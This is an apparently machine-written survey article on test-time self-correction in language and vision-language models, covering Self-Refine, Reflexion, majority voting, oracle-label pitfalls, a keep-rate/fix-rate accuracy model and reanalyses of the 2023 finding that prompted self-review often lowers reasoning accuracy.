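# Iterative self-verification and self-correction at test time in language and multimodal models

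## What does it mean for a model to check and revise its own answer?

In iterative self-correction, a language model writes an answer, checks it for faults and writes a new version, sometimes several times, before anyone uses the result. It is a form of test-time scaling, which *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) defines as improving a fixed model "by spending more computation at inference rather than on training". Inference means running a trained model on a question. It does not change the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

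Self-correction is appealing partly because it could save money. A small model that gets more computation per question can sometimes match a much larger one, at least on problems that the small model already solves some of the time. That extra computation can go to either several independent attempts or repeated revision of a single one. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask at the start of *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* why a model that can correct its answer does not give the correct answer the first time. One possible answer is that a model writes from left to right and has to commit to each step before it has generated the steps that follow, whereas it can use the whole answer when it reviews. Experiments are needed to show whether that advantage is large enough to matter.

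### Drawing many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely tokens. With sampling, the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

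Most of the methods here also rely on chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its final answer. For example, if a car park has three cars and two more arrive, a model asked for the total writes "There were three cars. Two more arrived. 3 + 2 = 5" before it answers "five". A later check can inspect these steps, and two samples can reach an answer through different steps.

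In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) used this variety to choose an answer. They sampled 40 chains of thought for each question, discarded the reasoning and returned the most common final answer. This majority vote, also called self-consistency, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. They explained that correct chains tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. A vote therefore cannot help where the model's most common answer is wrong. It also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which makes it hard to apply to proofs because two proofs of the same theorem rarely match word for word.

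Best-of-N also draws N independent answers, but it returns the one a verifier prefers. A verifier judges answers, and it can be the same model under a different instruction, a trained copy, another model, or a program. It can pass a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a correct one (a false reject). In *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*, Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) scored answers either by the probability the model itself had assigned to them or by asking a separate model, and they warned that a model may overrate its own output.

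Majority vote and best-of-N are parallel methods, since no attempt depends on any other, and both can succeed only if at least one attempt is right. If a single attempt is right with probability p, the chance that N attempts contain at least one right answer is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For N = 100, that is about 63% when p = 1% but under 10% when p = 0.1%, and the method must still pick the right answer out of the hundred. *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes the result as a plateau, where each further problem often needs exponentially more computation once the easy ones are solved.

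The alternative is to work in sequence, so that later computation depends on earlier steps. Revision is the clearest example. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that a system can also combine the two approaches by running several chains of revisions in parallel and selecting the best answer across them.

### The basic loop

Ahmadpour and colleagues write the procedure as a short algorithm, where M is the model, x is the question and T is the maximum number of rounds.

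1. Draft. The model answers the question: y₀ = M(x).
2. Critique. The model receives the question and its current answer, with an instruction to find errors, gaps or possible improvements. The result is a written account of what is wrong, fₜ = M(x, yₜ, "feedback").
3. Stop or go on. If the critique finds nothing to improve, the loop ends and returns yₜ.
4. Revise. Otherwise the model receives the question, the answer and the critique, and writes a new answer, yₜ₊₁ = M(x, yₜ, fₜ, "refine"). The loop goes back to step 2 unless it has used up its T rounds, in which case it returns the latest version.

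The question x can include images as well as text. Ahmadpour and colleagues ran the loop on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The steps are the same, but the critique has to cover both what the model read from the image and what it concluded from it.

Each round adds two model calls to the one that produced the initial answer, so one round takes three calls and two rounds take five. Some versions skip the written critique and prompt the model directly for a better answer.

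Huang and colleagues published full transcripts from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, including one in which the model successfully corrects its own answer. In the problem, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. Each bag costs $2, so she needs 16 × 0.75 = 12 bags, for a total of $24. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave nine bags and a total of $18. When told to review its answer and find problems, the model recalculated, got 12 bags, and revised the total to $24.

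A critique can lead to a correct answer even when it misidentifies the error. The critique behind this repair wrongly faulted the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states, and missed the real mistake.

Suppose the loop runs for a second round. The answer going in is $24, which is correct, so the model should leave it unchanged. But the instruction is still to find problems, and if the review subtracted the four absent friends again, the total would return to $18. Huang and colleagues recorded a case in which review made a correct answer wrong. In that problem, Terry eats two yogurts a day, four yogurts cost $5, and theத task is to find the cost of 30 days. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. On review, it correctly calculated that Terry spends $2.50 a day and needs 15 packs of four. It then multiplied the daily cost by the number of packs and changed its final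 answer to $37.50, with an apology for the earlier "mistake".

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

The best-known version of this loop is *Self-Refine*, published in 2023 by Madaan, Tandon and colleagues. It uses one model to draft, critique and revise an answer, with no extra training. Earlier answers and critiques stay in the prompt so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. In one dialogue example, a user asks why the speaker likes reading, and the draft reply is "That's just the way it is". The model criticizes this reply as brief and uninformative, then revises it to explain that reading is a way to keep learning and exploring new ideas.

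Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over direct generation with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The gains came from tasks such as dialogue, changing the sentiment of a review and improving code, and they shrank with each round. Mathematics was the exception, and in their conference slides they list the math benchmark GSM8K among the cases where the method does not work because "It's hard to spot mistakes!" A paragraph with an arithmetic error reads as well as a correct one, so finding the error means redoing the calculation, whereas any reader can tell that a reply is curt.

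Even on writing tasks, part of the apparent gain from self-correction came from a clearer description of the task. In one task, which was to write text using all of 20 to 30 given words, Self-Refine raised the share of words covered from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues pointed out that the first prompt didn't clearly require all the words, while the critique prompt told the model to identify missing ones. When the first prompt stated the requirement clearly, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% in a single attempt.

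In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) built a variant that carries lessons from one attempt to the next. An actor attempts the task and an evaluator scores the attempt. A third model call then turns the score and the record of the attempt into a short written lesson. The next attempt starts afresh, with up to three lessons in the prompt. In a text-based household game, an agent that had to examine a mug under a desk lamp picked up the mug first, then failed to find and use the lamp. Its lesson was to look for the lamp first, and its second attempt succeeded. Over 12 rounds of attempts, the system completed 130 of the game's 134 tasks.

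For programming, the evaluator was a set of tests that the model wrote and an interpreter ran. On HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 80% to 91%. On a similar collection called MBPP, it fell from 80% to 77%, and Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. The loop ended once a program passed every self-written test, even if the program was wrong. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval.

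They also tested the system with parts removed on 50 hard Rust problems, where GPT-4 alone solved 60%. With both tests and written lessons, it solved 68%. With only tests it stayed at 60%, and with only lessons it fell to 52%, because the model could not tell when a program was already right and kept editing it. Each eight-point difference is only four problems, so the sizes are rough, but the pattern matches the yogurt transcript.

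### Where the feedback comes from

In Reflexion's programming runs, the interpreter gave the model new information about what its code did when it ran. This is external feedback, which can come from a test, a tool, a search engine, a person or another model. Huang and colleagues used the term intrinsic self-correction for the opposite case, where the model has only the question and its own output. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that the two need to be reported separately because a gain with external feedback does not show that the model can find its own mistakes.

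In practice, models revise their answers much better with feedback than without it. They can generally use a good critique but have more trouble producing one. *RefineBench* (2025) tests models on 1,000 problems in 11 domains. Most gained little from five turns of unaided revision but improved a great deal once they were told what to fix. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds a similar split across studies of arithmetic, commonsense, planning and coding. Intrinsic self-correction had mixed and often negative results, while external or stronger feedback beat the baseline in every comparison the survey lists.

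An oracle label, the known correct answer, is a kind of external feedback that needs particular caution. The experimenter uses it to decide when to stop the loop, so the model tries again only if its current answer doesn't match the label. Because the model never revises a correct answer, accuracy cannot fall, however poor the critiques are.

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with five options per question. Its first answers were right 75.8% of the time. Up to two rounds of self-correction raised accuracy to 89.7% when oracle labels were used to stop revision once an answer was correct. With the same stopping rule, random guessing among the untried options would have raised accuracy to 87.9%, because two guesses among the four remaining options would fix half of the wrong answers. Guessing would therefore have achieved nearly all of the reported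 gain without any reasoning about the question. When Huang and colleagues removed the labels, self-correction lowered accuracy below 75.8%.

Reflexion's results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, have the same weakness. The evaluator compared each answer with the correct one, and the system retried only the failures. GPT-4, given the relevant passages, improved from 68% to 80% on 100 questions. The written lessons added eight points over just showing the model its last attempt, but a user who does not know the answer could not run this loop. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, call such set-ups unrealistic and do not count them as evidence that models can correct themselves. Oracle runs can still help diagnose why self-correction fails. Self-Refine improved on mathematics when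 it had oracle feedback, which suggests that finding the mistakes was a bigger obstacle there than fixing them.

A unit test is a different matter, because a programmer can often write down what a program should do without having the program.

### One response or many, one model or several

In all the loops described so far, an outside program calls the model separately for each draft, critique and revision. A reasoning model can do something similar within a single response. Developers train such a model, usually by reinforcement learning (which rewards outputs that score well), to write a long chain of thought before answering. Partway through, it may stop, recompute a step and change its approach. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) treats this as a separate category, internal scaling, in which the model varies the length of its output with the difficulty of the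 question. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes prompting the model to go back over what it has written by blocking the marker that ends its thinking and adding the word "Wait".

When a model checks and revises its answer in separate calls, an engineer can count the rounds, read every draft and replace the checker. In one continuous response the drafts run together, and it is often unclear whether a passage that looks like a check affected the answer. A separate body of research studies this question. A model that is good at one form of revision is not necessarily good at the other. In RefineBench, even reasoning models struggled to improve their answers over several separate turns because they kept returning to points they had already addressed.

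Different models can also fill the roles in the loop. Self-Refine used a single model throughout, but other systems train a copy to act as critic, or pair a large model with a small one trained only to give feedback. Specialisation may help, since a model that misread the question while drafting may well misread it again while checking. But if a second model writes the critique, it is partly responsible for a good result, so Kamoi and colleagues do not accept such pairings as evidence that a model can improve its own answers. They do accept them in comparisons of which method gives the best final output, provided that these include majority vote and best-of-N with comparable compute. Neither of those methods counts as self-correction under their definition, because neither revises an answer.

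## What determines whether accuracy rises or falls over the rounds?

A round of revision can repair a wrong answer, as it did with the gift bags, or spoil a right one, as it did with the yogurts. Accuracy over a set of questions rises if a round repairs more answers than it spoils. The keep rate is the chance that a correct answer is still correct after a round, and the fix rate is the chance that a wrong answer has become correct. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) defined both, under the names Confidence Level and Critique Score. A later paper from the same group, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), showed that if the two rates stay constant, measurements from a single round are enough to predict accuracy over many rounds.

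### From two rates to a curve

The correct answers after a round are the ones that survived it plus the ones it repaired. If Accₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

Accₜ₊₁ = Accₜ × keep + (1 − Accₜ) × fix.

This is bookkeeping, and it holds for any loop if the rates are the ones measured in that round. The theory starts with the assumption that they are the same in every round. In that case there is an accuracy U that a round leaves unchanged, and putting U on both sides of the equation gives

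U = fix / (1 − keep + fix).

Subtracting U from both sides of the first equation then gives Accₜ₊₁ − U = (keep − fix) × (Accₜ − U). Each round multiplies the distance from U by the same factor, a = keep − fix, so after t rounds

Accₜ = U − aᵗ (U − Acc₀).

A correct answer is normally more likely to stay correct than a wrong one is to become correct, so a lies between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore moves steadily towards U, rising if it started below U and falling if it started above.

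Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly at first and has a fix rate of 0.20. The table shows its accuracy after each round for three keep rates.

| Keep rate | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Limit U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 65% | 68.8% | 75.3% | 80% |
| 0.85 | 60% | 59% | 58.4% | 57.5% | 57.1% |
| 1.00 | 60% | 68% | 74.4% | 86.9% | 100% |

Out of 100 questions, the first round corrects eight wrong answers in every row. It also makes three correct answers wrong when the keep rate is 0.95 and nine when it is 0.85, so accuracy rises by five percentage points in the first case and falls by one in the second.

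Yang and colleagues concluded that the limit accuracy approaches over many rounds depends only on the keep rate and the fix rate, not on the starting accuracy. With a keep rate of 0.95 and a fix rate of 0.20, even a model that started with every answer right would fall toward 80%. The speed depends on a, the fraction of the gap between accuracy and its limit that remains after each round. After ten rounds, about 35% of the original gap remains if a is 0.9, and about a ten-millionth remains if a is 0.2.

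The last corollary covers the oracle case in the bottom row, where the loop never revises a correct answer. The keep rate is then 1 and the formula becomes Accₜ = 1 − (1 − fix)ᵗ (1 − Acc₀), which approaches 100% for any fix rate above zero. It has the same form as the chance that at least one of N independent attempts is right, because each round is another chance to succeed and correct answers are never lost.

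### The break-even point

A round raises accuracy only if

(1 − Acc) × fix > Acc × (1 − keep).

Accuracy rises in a round only if the fix rate exceeds the share of correct answers that the round breaks, multiplied by Acc / (1 − Acc). *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that this multiplier climbs steeply, from 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. At 95%, there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so a loop that breaks more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

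One of Reitich's experiments shows that accuracy can fall despite a high fix rate. Llama 3.2, a small open model, solved 500 arithmetic problems and then solved them again with a worked solution from another model, Mistral, in its prompt. On the second pass, it fixed 32 of its 81 wrong answers (40%) but broke 114 of its 419 correct ones (27%), so accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%.

The same effect appears within a benchmark when the questions vary in difficulty. *MatSciBench* (2025) tested self-correction on materials-science questions with five models not using extended reasoning. Self-correction made 342 answers worse and 233 better. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions and by 1.1% on hard ones, where there were fewer correct answers to spoil and more errors to find. In about 70% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the main cause was a critique that reported a nonexistent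 error.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that this matters most for reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly. Their remaining errors may also be harder to fix. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper proposes that this is because stronger models make "deeper" errors. If so, a better model has to fix a larger share of its errors to keep its accuracy from falling, but it actually fixes a smaller share.

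Published results often give only the accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to work out how often revision repairs wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones. Reitich shows this with an experiment by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 on GSM8K to 183 after one round. Nine answers were wrong at the start, so the round could have repaired none and broken eight, repaired all nine and broken 17, or done anything in between. With oracle labels, the score rose to 195. That procedure cannot break a correct answer, so it must have repaired exactly four wrong ones.

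### Letting a verifier choose what to revise

Many loops revise an answer only if a verifier rejects it. In these loops, the fix rate is the share of wrong answers that the verifier catches, multiplied by the share of those that revision repairs. The break rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier falsely rejects, multiplied by the share of those that revision damages. The loop helps only if the errors it catches and fixes outnumber the correct results it flags and breaks (Dastidar, 2026, *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*).

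In a hypothetical set of 500 problems, a model with 95% accuracy gets 475 right and 25 wrong. The verifier catches 14 of the 25 errors but also flags 80 correct answers. Revision fixes seven of the 14 caught errors and breaks eight of the 80 flagged correct answers. The round ends with 474 correct answers, one fewer than before, even though the verifier caught more than half of the errors and revision left most of the flagged correct answers intact.

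If a model gets 60% of the problems right, the same verifier catches 112 of its 200 errors, and the same revision step fixes 56 of those. The verifier also flags about 51 of the 300 correct answers, and revision breaks about five of those. Accuracy rises to roughly 70%. Although the verifier is no better than before, 69% of its flags now point to real errors, compared with 15% for the stronger model.

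With these repair and damage rates, flagging raises accuracy only if more than one flag in six is correct. As the model improves, a verifier with fixed error rates will fall below that level and start to lower accuracy, because it has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject. To break even at 95% accuracy, the verifier in the example can reject at most 15% of correct answers. At 99% accuracy, the limit is about 3%.

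Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested this accounting in *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, using external feedback from a checker that looks up chemical facts in databases. Across four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, 22% of the molecular formulas they gave were wrong. The checker caught 82% of these errors, and the models corrected 97% of the caught errors once they had the database value. These rates predict that 4.5% of formulas would still be wrong, close to the observed 4%.

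For formation energies, a measure of how stable a compound is, the same checker caught only 19% of errors. Polat and colleagues added a detector that flagged a value when repeated samples from the model disagreed. This raised the share of errors caught to about 94% but did not improve accuracy. On Claude Sonnet 5, the detector also flagged 94% of the correct values, and only 28% of the values it flagged were wrong. It also gave the model no reference value, so the model was often guessing again, and fewer than half of the flagged answers were correct after revision.

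Dastidar's own measurements show the opposite pattern. They come from a company's evaluation of its own spreadsheet agent, in which a program recalculated each workbook and a small trained model compared the results with the task. This verifier caught about 20% of the failures, and about 75% of those were then fixed. Dastidar saw no false alarm break correct work, but the loop fixed only six of 400 tasks, a gain of 1.5 percentage points.

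### How well the prediction holds

Yang and colleagues tested their formula on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and on eight datasets that covered arithmetic, coding, instruction following and multiple-choice questions. They estimated the keep and fix rates from one round, drew the predicted curve, and compared it with measured accuracy over five rounds. They prompted revisions by asking the question again. Measured accuracy closely matched the predicted curve and approached the predicted limit without passing it.

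Yang and colleagues also tested the formula's corollaries. They planted right and wrong first answers to set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy anywhere from 0% to 100%, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. When they prevented the model from revising correct answers, accuracy climbed towards 100%, as predicted. The formula also described how, with the prompt "Are you sure?", Llama3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K fell round by round towards a limit below its starting point. Yang and colleagues suggest comparing prompts by their predicted limits and choosing the one with the highest.

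This is decent evidence for a narrow claim. They ran only some of the 64 planned combinations of model and dataset because of the cost, and none of the eight models was a reasoning model. The first round is also a weak test, since the rates come from that round and, where a is small, most of the change is over by then. They write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction", but that conclusion depends on the low limits they measured. The formula allows a model with a high keep rate and a reasonable fix rate to reach a high limit.

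The early rounds also mattered most in later experiments. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the first correction gave most of the improvement on two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. But when every revision replaced the previous answer, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at round two and fell slightly at round three. Constant rates cannot produce a peak, because accuracy can only move towards U. In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) also found that more rounds did not always help. They revised eight chains in parallel and took a majority vote. On a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 25%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% with two, three, four and five rounds. Each question is worth 2.5 points, so the decline at five rounds is a drop of two questions and could easily be noise.

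### What the model can see

The derivation assumes that the prompt includes the model's latest answer but nothing else from earlier rounds. If so, nothing in the prompt distinguishes the second round from the fifth, and the model's chance of fixing a given wrong answer should be the same in both. Yang and colleagues built their loop this way and found that both rates stayed nearly constant on Llama3-8B. Many other loops, including Self-Refine, keep earlier answers and critiques in the prompt.

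A visible history can raise the keep rate while lowering the fix rate. *In-Place Feedback* (2025) gave models external corrections over a long dialogue. The keep rate, the share of correct content that survived each turn, stayed above 90%, and for two of the models, Gemma and Llama, it rose as the dialogue went on. The fix rate fell as the models took up fewer of the corrections, with the sharpest drop between turns five and nine. Later rounds therefore changed less than a forecast from the first round would suggest.

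The amount of reasoning a model does can also change between rounds. In *RefineBench*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens after its first turn and checked its own work much less often. Its scores fell over the same turns, and it had trouble keeping answers that were already correct. Rates measured in the first revision would poorly predict later revisions if the model reasons less in each one.

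Even if the model sees only its latest answer, it may miss the same errors in each new round. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) analyses a model whose repeated critiques all share one blind spot. Under that assumption, further critiques add only limited information about whether the answer is right, so the same model's tenth approval is much weaker evidence than approval from an independent checker.

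### Questions of unequal difficulty

A dataset's average rates can change over the rounds even if the rates for each question stay the same. For example, the earlier model with 60% accuracy might have an oracle that protects its correct answers. Of its 40 wrong answers in every 100, 20 might have a 40% chance of being fixed in each round, while the other 20 can never be fixed. The average fix rate in the first round is then 0.20, and accuracy rises to 68%, as in the table. Only 12 of the 32 remaining errors are fixable, so the average fix rate drops to 0.15 in the second round. Accuracy reaches 72.8% after that round and has a limit of 80%, whereas a constant fix rate of 0.20 would give 74.4% and a limit of 100%.

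The keep rate can drift too, usually upwards, because the least stable correct answers tend to be lost early. *Reinforce LLM Reasoning through Multi-Agent Reflection* (2025) tracked repairs and losses in a system trained to refine its answers. Repairs outnumbered losses at every turn, so accuracy kept rising. Losses fell even as the number of correct answers grew, so the keep rate must have risen.

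Reitich measured how much this matters for prediction, using arithmetic problems grouped by the number of nested operations. A single pair of rates, pooled across all levels, predicted accuracy to within about 0.8 percentage points when the test problems had the same mix of difficulty as the problems used to estimate the rates. When the test set contained only one level of difficulty, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level cut it to 3.8. GSM8K has no such labels, so Reitich tried simple features such as question length, but they separated the rates only weakly. Rates measured on one set of questions therefore may not hold on another.

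*The 4/δ Bound* (2025) extends the theory to loops in which a formal verifier, a program that proves properties of code, checks each attempt. The loop ends when the verifier accepts an attempt. By the paper's calculation, this takes about 4/δ steps, where δ is the chance that a step reduces the error, so a δ of 0.2 gives about 20 steps. The guarantee holds only if δ is above zero, so it does not cover problems the model can never fix.

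A more direct solution is to give each question its own pair of rates. *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) does this with a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one, with the two states "correct" and "incorrect". The formulas for the limit and the speed are the same as before, but they apply to each question separately. If a round fixes a wrong answer 2% of the time and breaks a correct one 1% of the time, the probability of a correct answer approaches two-thirds, but it takes about 23 rounds to close half of the gap between the starting probability and that limit.

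Liu and colleagues tested the idea on DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, with the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition for US high-school students. The model had failed nine of these problems even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. They ran 64 chains of revision on each of the nine, for up to 80 rounds, and a majority vote over the chains solved five. On two of the five, accuracy quickly settled at a high level. On another two it settled quickly but with many chains still wrong, and on the last it was still rising slowly near the end. Across all 60 problems, the average accuracy of a single chain rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 exam and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 exam.

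A vote across chains can succeed under weaker conditions than a single chain. A single chain is usually right in the long run only if it fixes answers more often than it breaks them. But because chains that are wrong tend to give different answers, a vote can succeed with only 30% of chains correct if no wrong answer gets more than 20%. Bilal and colleagues make a similar case for voting, which they found suppressed the harmful changes in individual chains. However, the method takes a lot of compute, and eighty rounds on one of the AIME problems used about 10 million tokens.

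Liu and colleagues let their chains continue whether or not the model approved its answer. They also analysed a loop that stops after five approvals in a row, a rule taken from a system for olympiad proofs, where false accepts are a serious concern. If a model approves a particular wrong answer 90% of the time, five independent checks will all approve it 59% of the time. They proved that when the chance of five such approvals in a row is at least as high as the fix rate, a chain that starts with a wrong answer has at most an even chance of ending with a correct one. On the nine hard AIME problems, a loop that used this rule and also gave up after ten failed checks in a row solved only two. It gave up too early on some of the others and accepted wrong answers on one.

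## Why did early prompted self-correction make reasoning worse?

In 2023, several papers reported that a language model could improve its reasoning when prompted to review its answer. Huang and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, reran some of these methods without using any information about which answers were right. After two rounds of revision, all four models were less accurate than before on every benchmark tested.

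### The 2023 experiments

Huang and colleagues used the usual loop of draft, critique and revision. After the model gave its first answer, they told it to "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then, "Based on the problems you found, improve your answer". They took this wording from RCI, a method that Kim, Baldi and McAleer had published earlier that year. For GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, Huang's team used a more balanced review prompt, which told the model to assume that its answer could be correct or incorrect.

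GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions. The other models answered a random sample of 200 questions from each dataset, to save money.

| Model | Benchmark | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
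| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

Each question in a sample of 200 is worth half a percentage point, so GPT-4's fall on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 answers. The evidence of harm is strong for Llama 2 and for GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA. GPT-4 Turbo had a net loss of only three answers on GSM8K and two on CommonSenseQA, which could be chance, so its results show only that two rounds of review brought no gain. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) also reported, from a separate analysis, that the most powerful models of the time still struggled to correct themselves.

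### How a review spoiled correct answers

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to make a correct one wrong than to correct a wrong one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

Self-correction did more harm on CommonSenseQA because the wrong options often sound relevant. Asked what would result from a fencing thrust with a sharp sword towards a person, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound". On review, it argued that fencers use blunted swords in controlled matches, although the question specified a sharp one, and switched to "competition".

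The instruction to find problems also implies that there are some. Huang and colleagues tried other wordings on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2. With "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4 Turbo ended with only one fewer correct answer on each benchmark. Llama 2 scored 58.0% in the first round on GSM8K, better than with the earlier prompt, but fell to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA. The wording affected how much accuracy dropped, but none of the three review prompts improved it.

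Huang and colleagues offered an intuitive explanation. A well-trained model with a good prompt should already give a first answer close to its best. A review adds text to the prompt without adding information about the problem, and that text can lead the model to change its first answer.

### Three faults in the earlier positive results

One problem was the use of oracle labels, on which both RCI and Reflexion relied. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on CommonSenseQA with the labels, but only 38.1% after one round of self-correction without them.

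Another fault was comparing methods that used different numbers of answers. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Du and colleagues reported that this improved reasoning, but they compared it with a majority vote over only three answers. Three copies that debate for two rounds produce nine, including their initial answers. When Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 on the full GSM8K test set, debate scored 83.0%, slightly above the 82.5% from a three-answer vote. A vote over nine answers scored 88.2%. The second round of debate added nothing, since accuracy after the first was 83.2%. Huang and colleagues argued that debate worked as a kind of voting and that critique had little to do with the improvement.

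Some experiments also started from a weak first prompt, as in Self-Refine's word-inclusion task, CommonGen-Hard. When Huang and colleagues applied Self-Refine's revision prompts to drafts from their own clearer first prompt, coverage fell from 81.8% to 75.1% after seven calls. Kamoi and colleagues also found that some of Self-Refine's first prompts included worked examples with the wrong target labels, and that studies of removing harmful content often did not ask for harmless text in the first prompt.

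### Did the prompts cause the damage?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blamed the losses on biased prompts and on random sampling during the review. They kept the first prompt from the 2023 experiments and compared three sets of review prompts at temperature 0 (greedy decoding). One set told the model to find problems. Another asked whether the answer was correct and, if not, where its logic went wrong. The third set was neutral. It asked the model to verify that it had given "the most appropriate answer" and avoided words such as "incorrect" and "improve".

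The table shows what GPT-3.5 did on the 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, starting from 75.9% accuracy.

| Review prompt | Correct answers broken | Wrong answers repaired | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find problems | 149 | 32 | 66.3% |
| Correct or incorrect? | 57 | 16 | 72.6% |
| Neutral | 11 | 12 | 76.0% |

The neutral prompt helped mainly because it led the model to change fewer answers. It prevented most of the changes from right to wrong, but it also cut the number of wrong answers fixed by more than half, and the net gain was one question. If the model kept correct answers and fixed wrong ones at the same rates over further rounds, accuracy would approach about 40% with the "find problems" prompt and 77% with the neutral one. In a transcript that Liu and colleagues published, the model confirmed the correct answer of $75 to the yogurt problem after a neutral review.

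Across all questions in six benchmarks, the neutral prompt raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 74.8% to 75.9%, or 38 more correct answers out of about 3,500. Of those 38, 27 came from two benchmarks with fewer than 300 questions between them. The "find problems" prompt did better than the neutral one on GSM8K, where it corrected 17 of GPT-3.5's wrong answers and made nine right answers wrong. The neutral prompt corrected four and made no right answers wrong.

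Their second explanation, random sampling, fits GPT-3.5 better than the other models. GPT-3.5 usually gave its verdict on an answer before its reasons, so one randomly sampled token could decide the outcome. With the neutral prompt, review raised the score by 0.1 points at temperature 0 but lowered it by 1.9 at temperature 1. GPT-4 Turbo gave its reasons first and showed no comparable decline. Temperature cannot account for all the 2023 losses, because Huang and colleagues had already used temperature 0 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2.

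Prompts and temperature also don't explain why GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell so far in the original 2023 experiment. Liu and colleagues measured a loss of about nine points with the "find problems" prompt at temperature 1, compared with 38 in that experiment. They list a later version of GPT-3.5, which may account for much of the difference.

Some of their gains could also have come from a better first prompt. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA without writing out its reasoning, it scored 75.35%. A review that gave reasons before a verdict raised this to 75.92%, the same score the model got when the first prompt asked for reasoning. Their largest improvements have a similar weakness. Qwen2.5-14B rose from 74.5% to 88.6% on GSM8K, but the much smaller 3B version scored 85.2% on its first attempt, so the 14B model's initial score was probably lower than it could have achieved without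 review.

### When prompting alone can work

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed research published up to May 2024 and argued that much of the disagreement came from papers testing different claims. The claim might be that a model can improve its best first answer unaided, that it can do so with external information, or that the final result beats other methods. Evidence for one claim may not support another. For example, the RARR method searches the web only when it revises. Its gains may show only that search is useful, since the model could also have searched before answering. A code interpreter is different, because there is no program to run until the model has written one.

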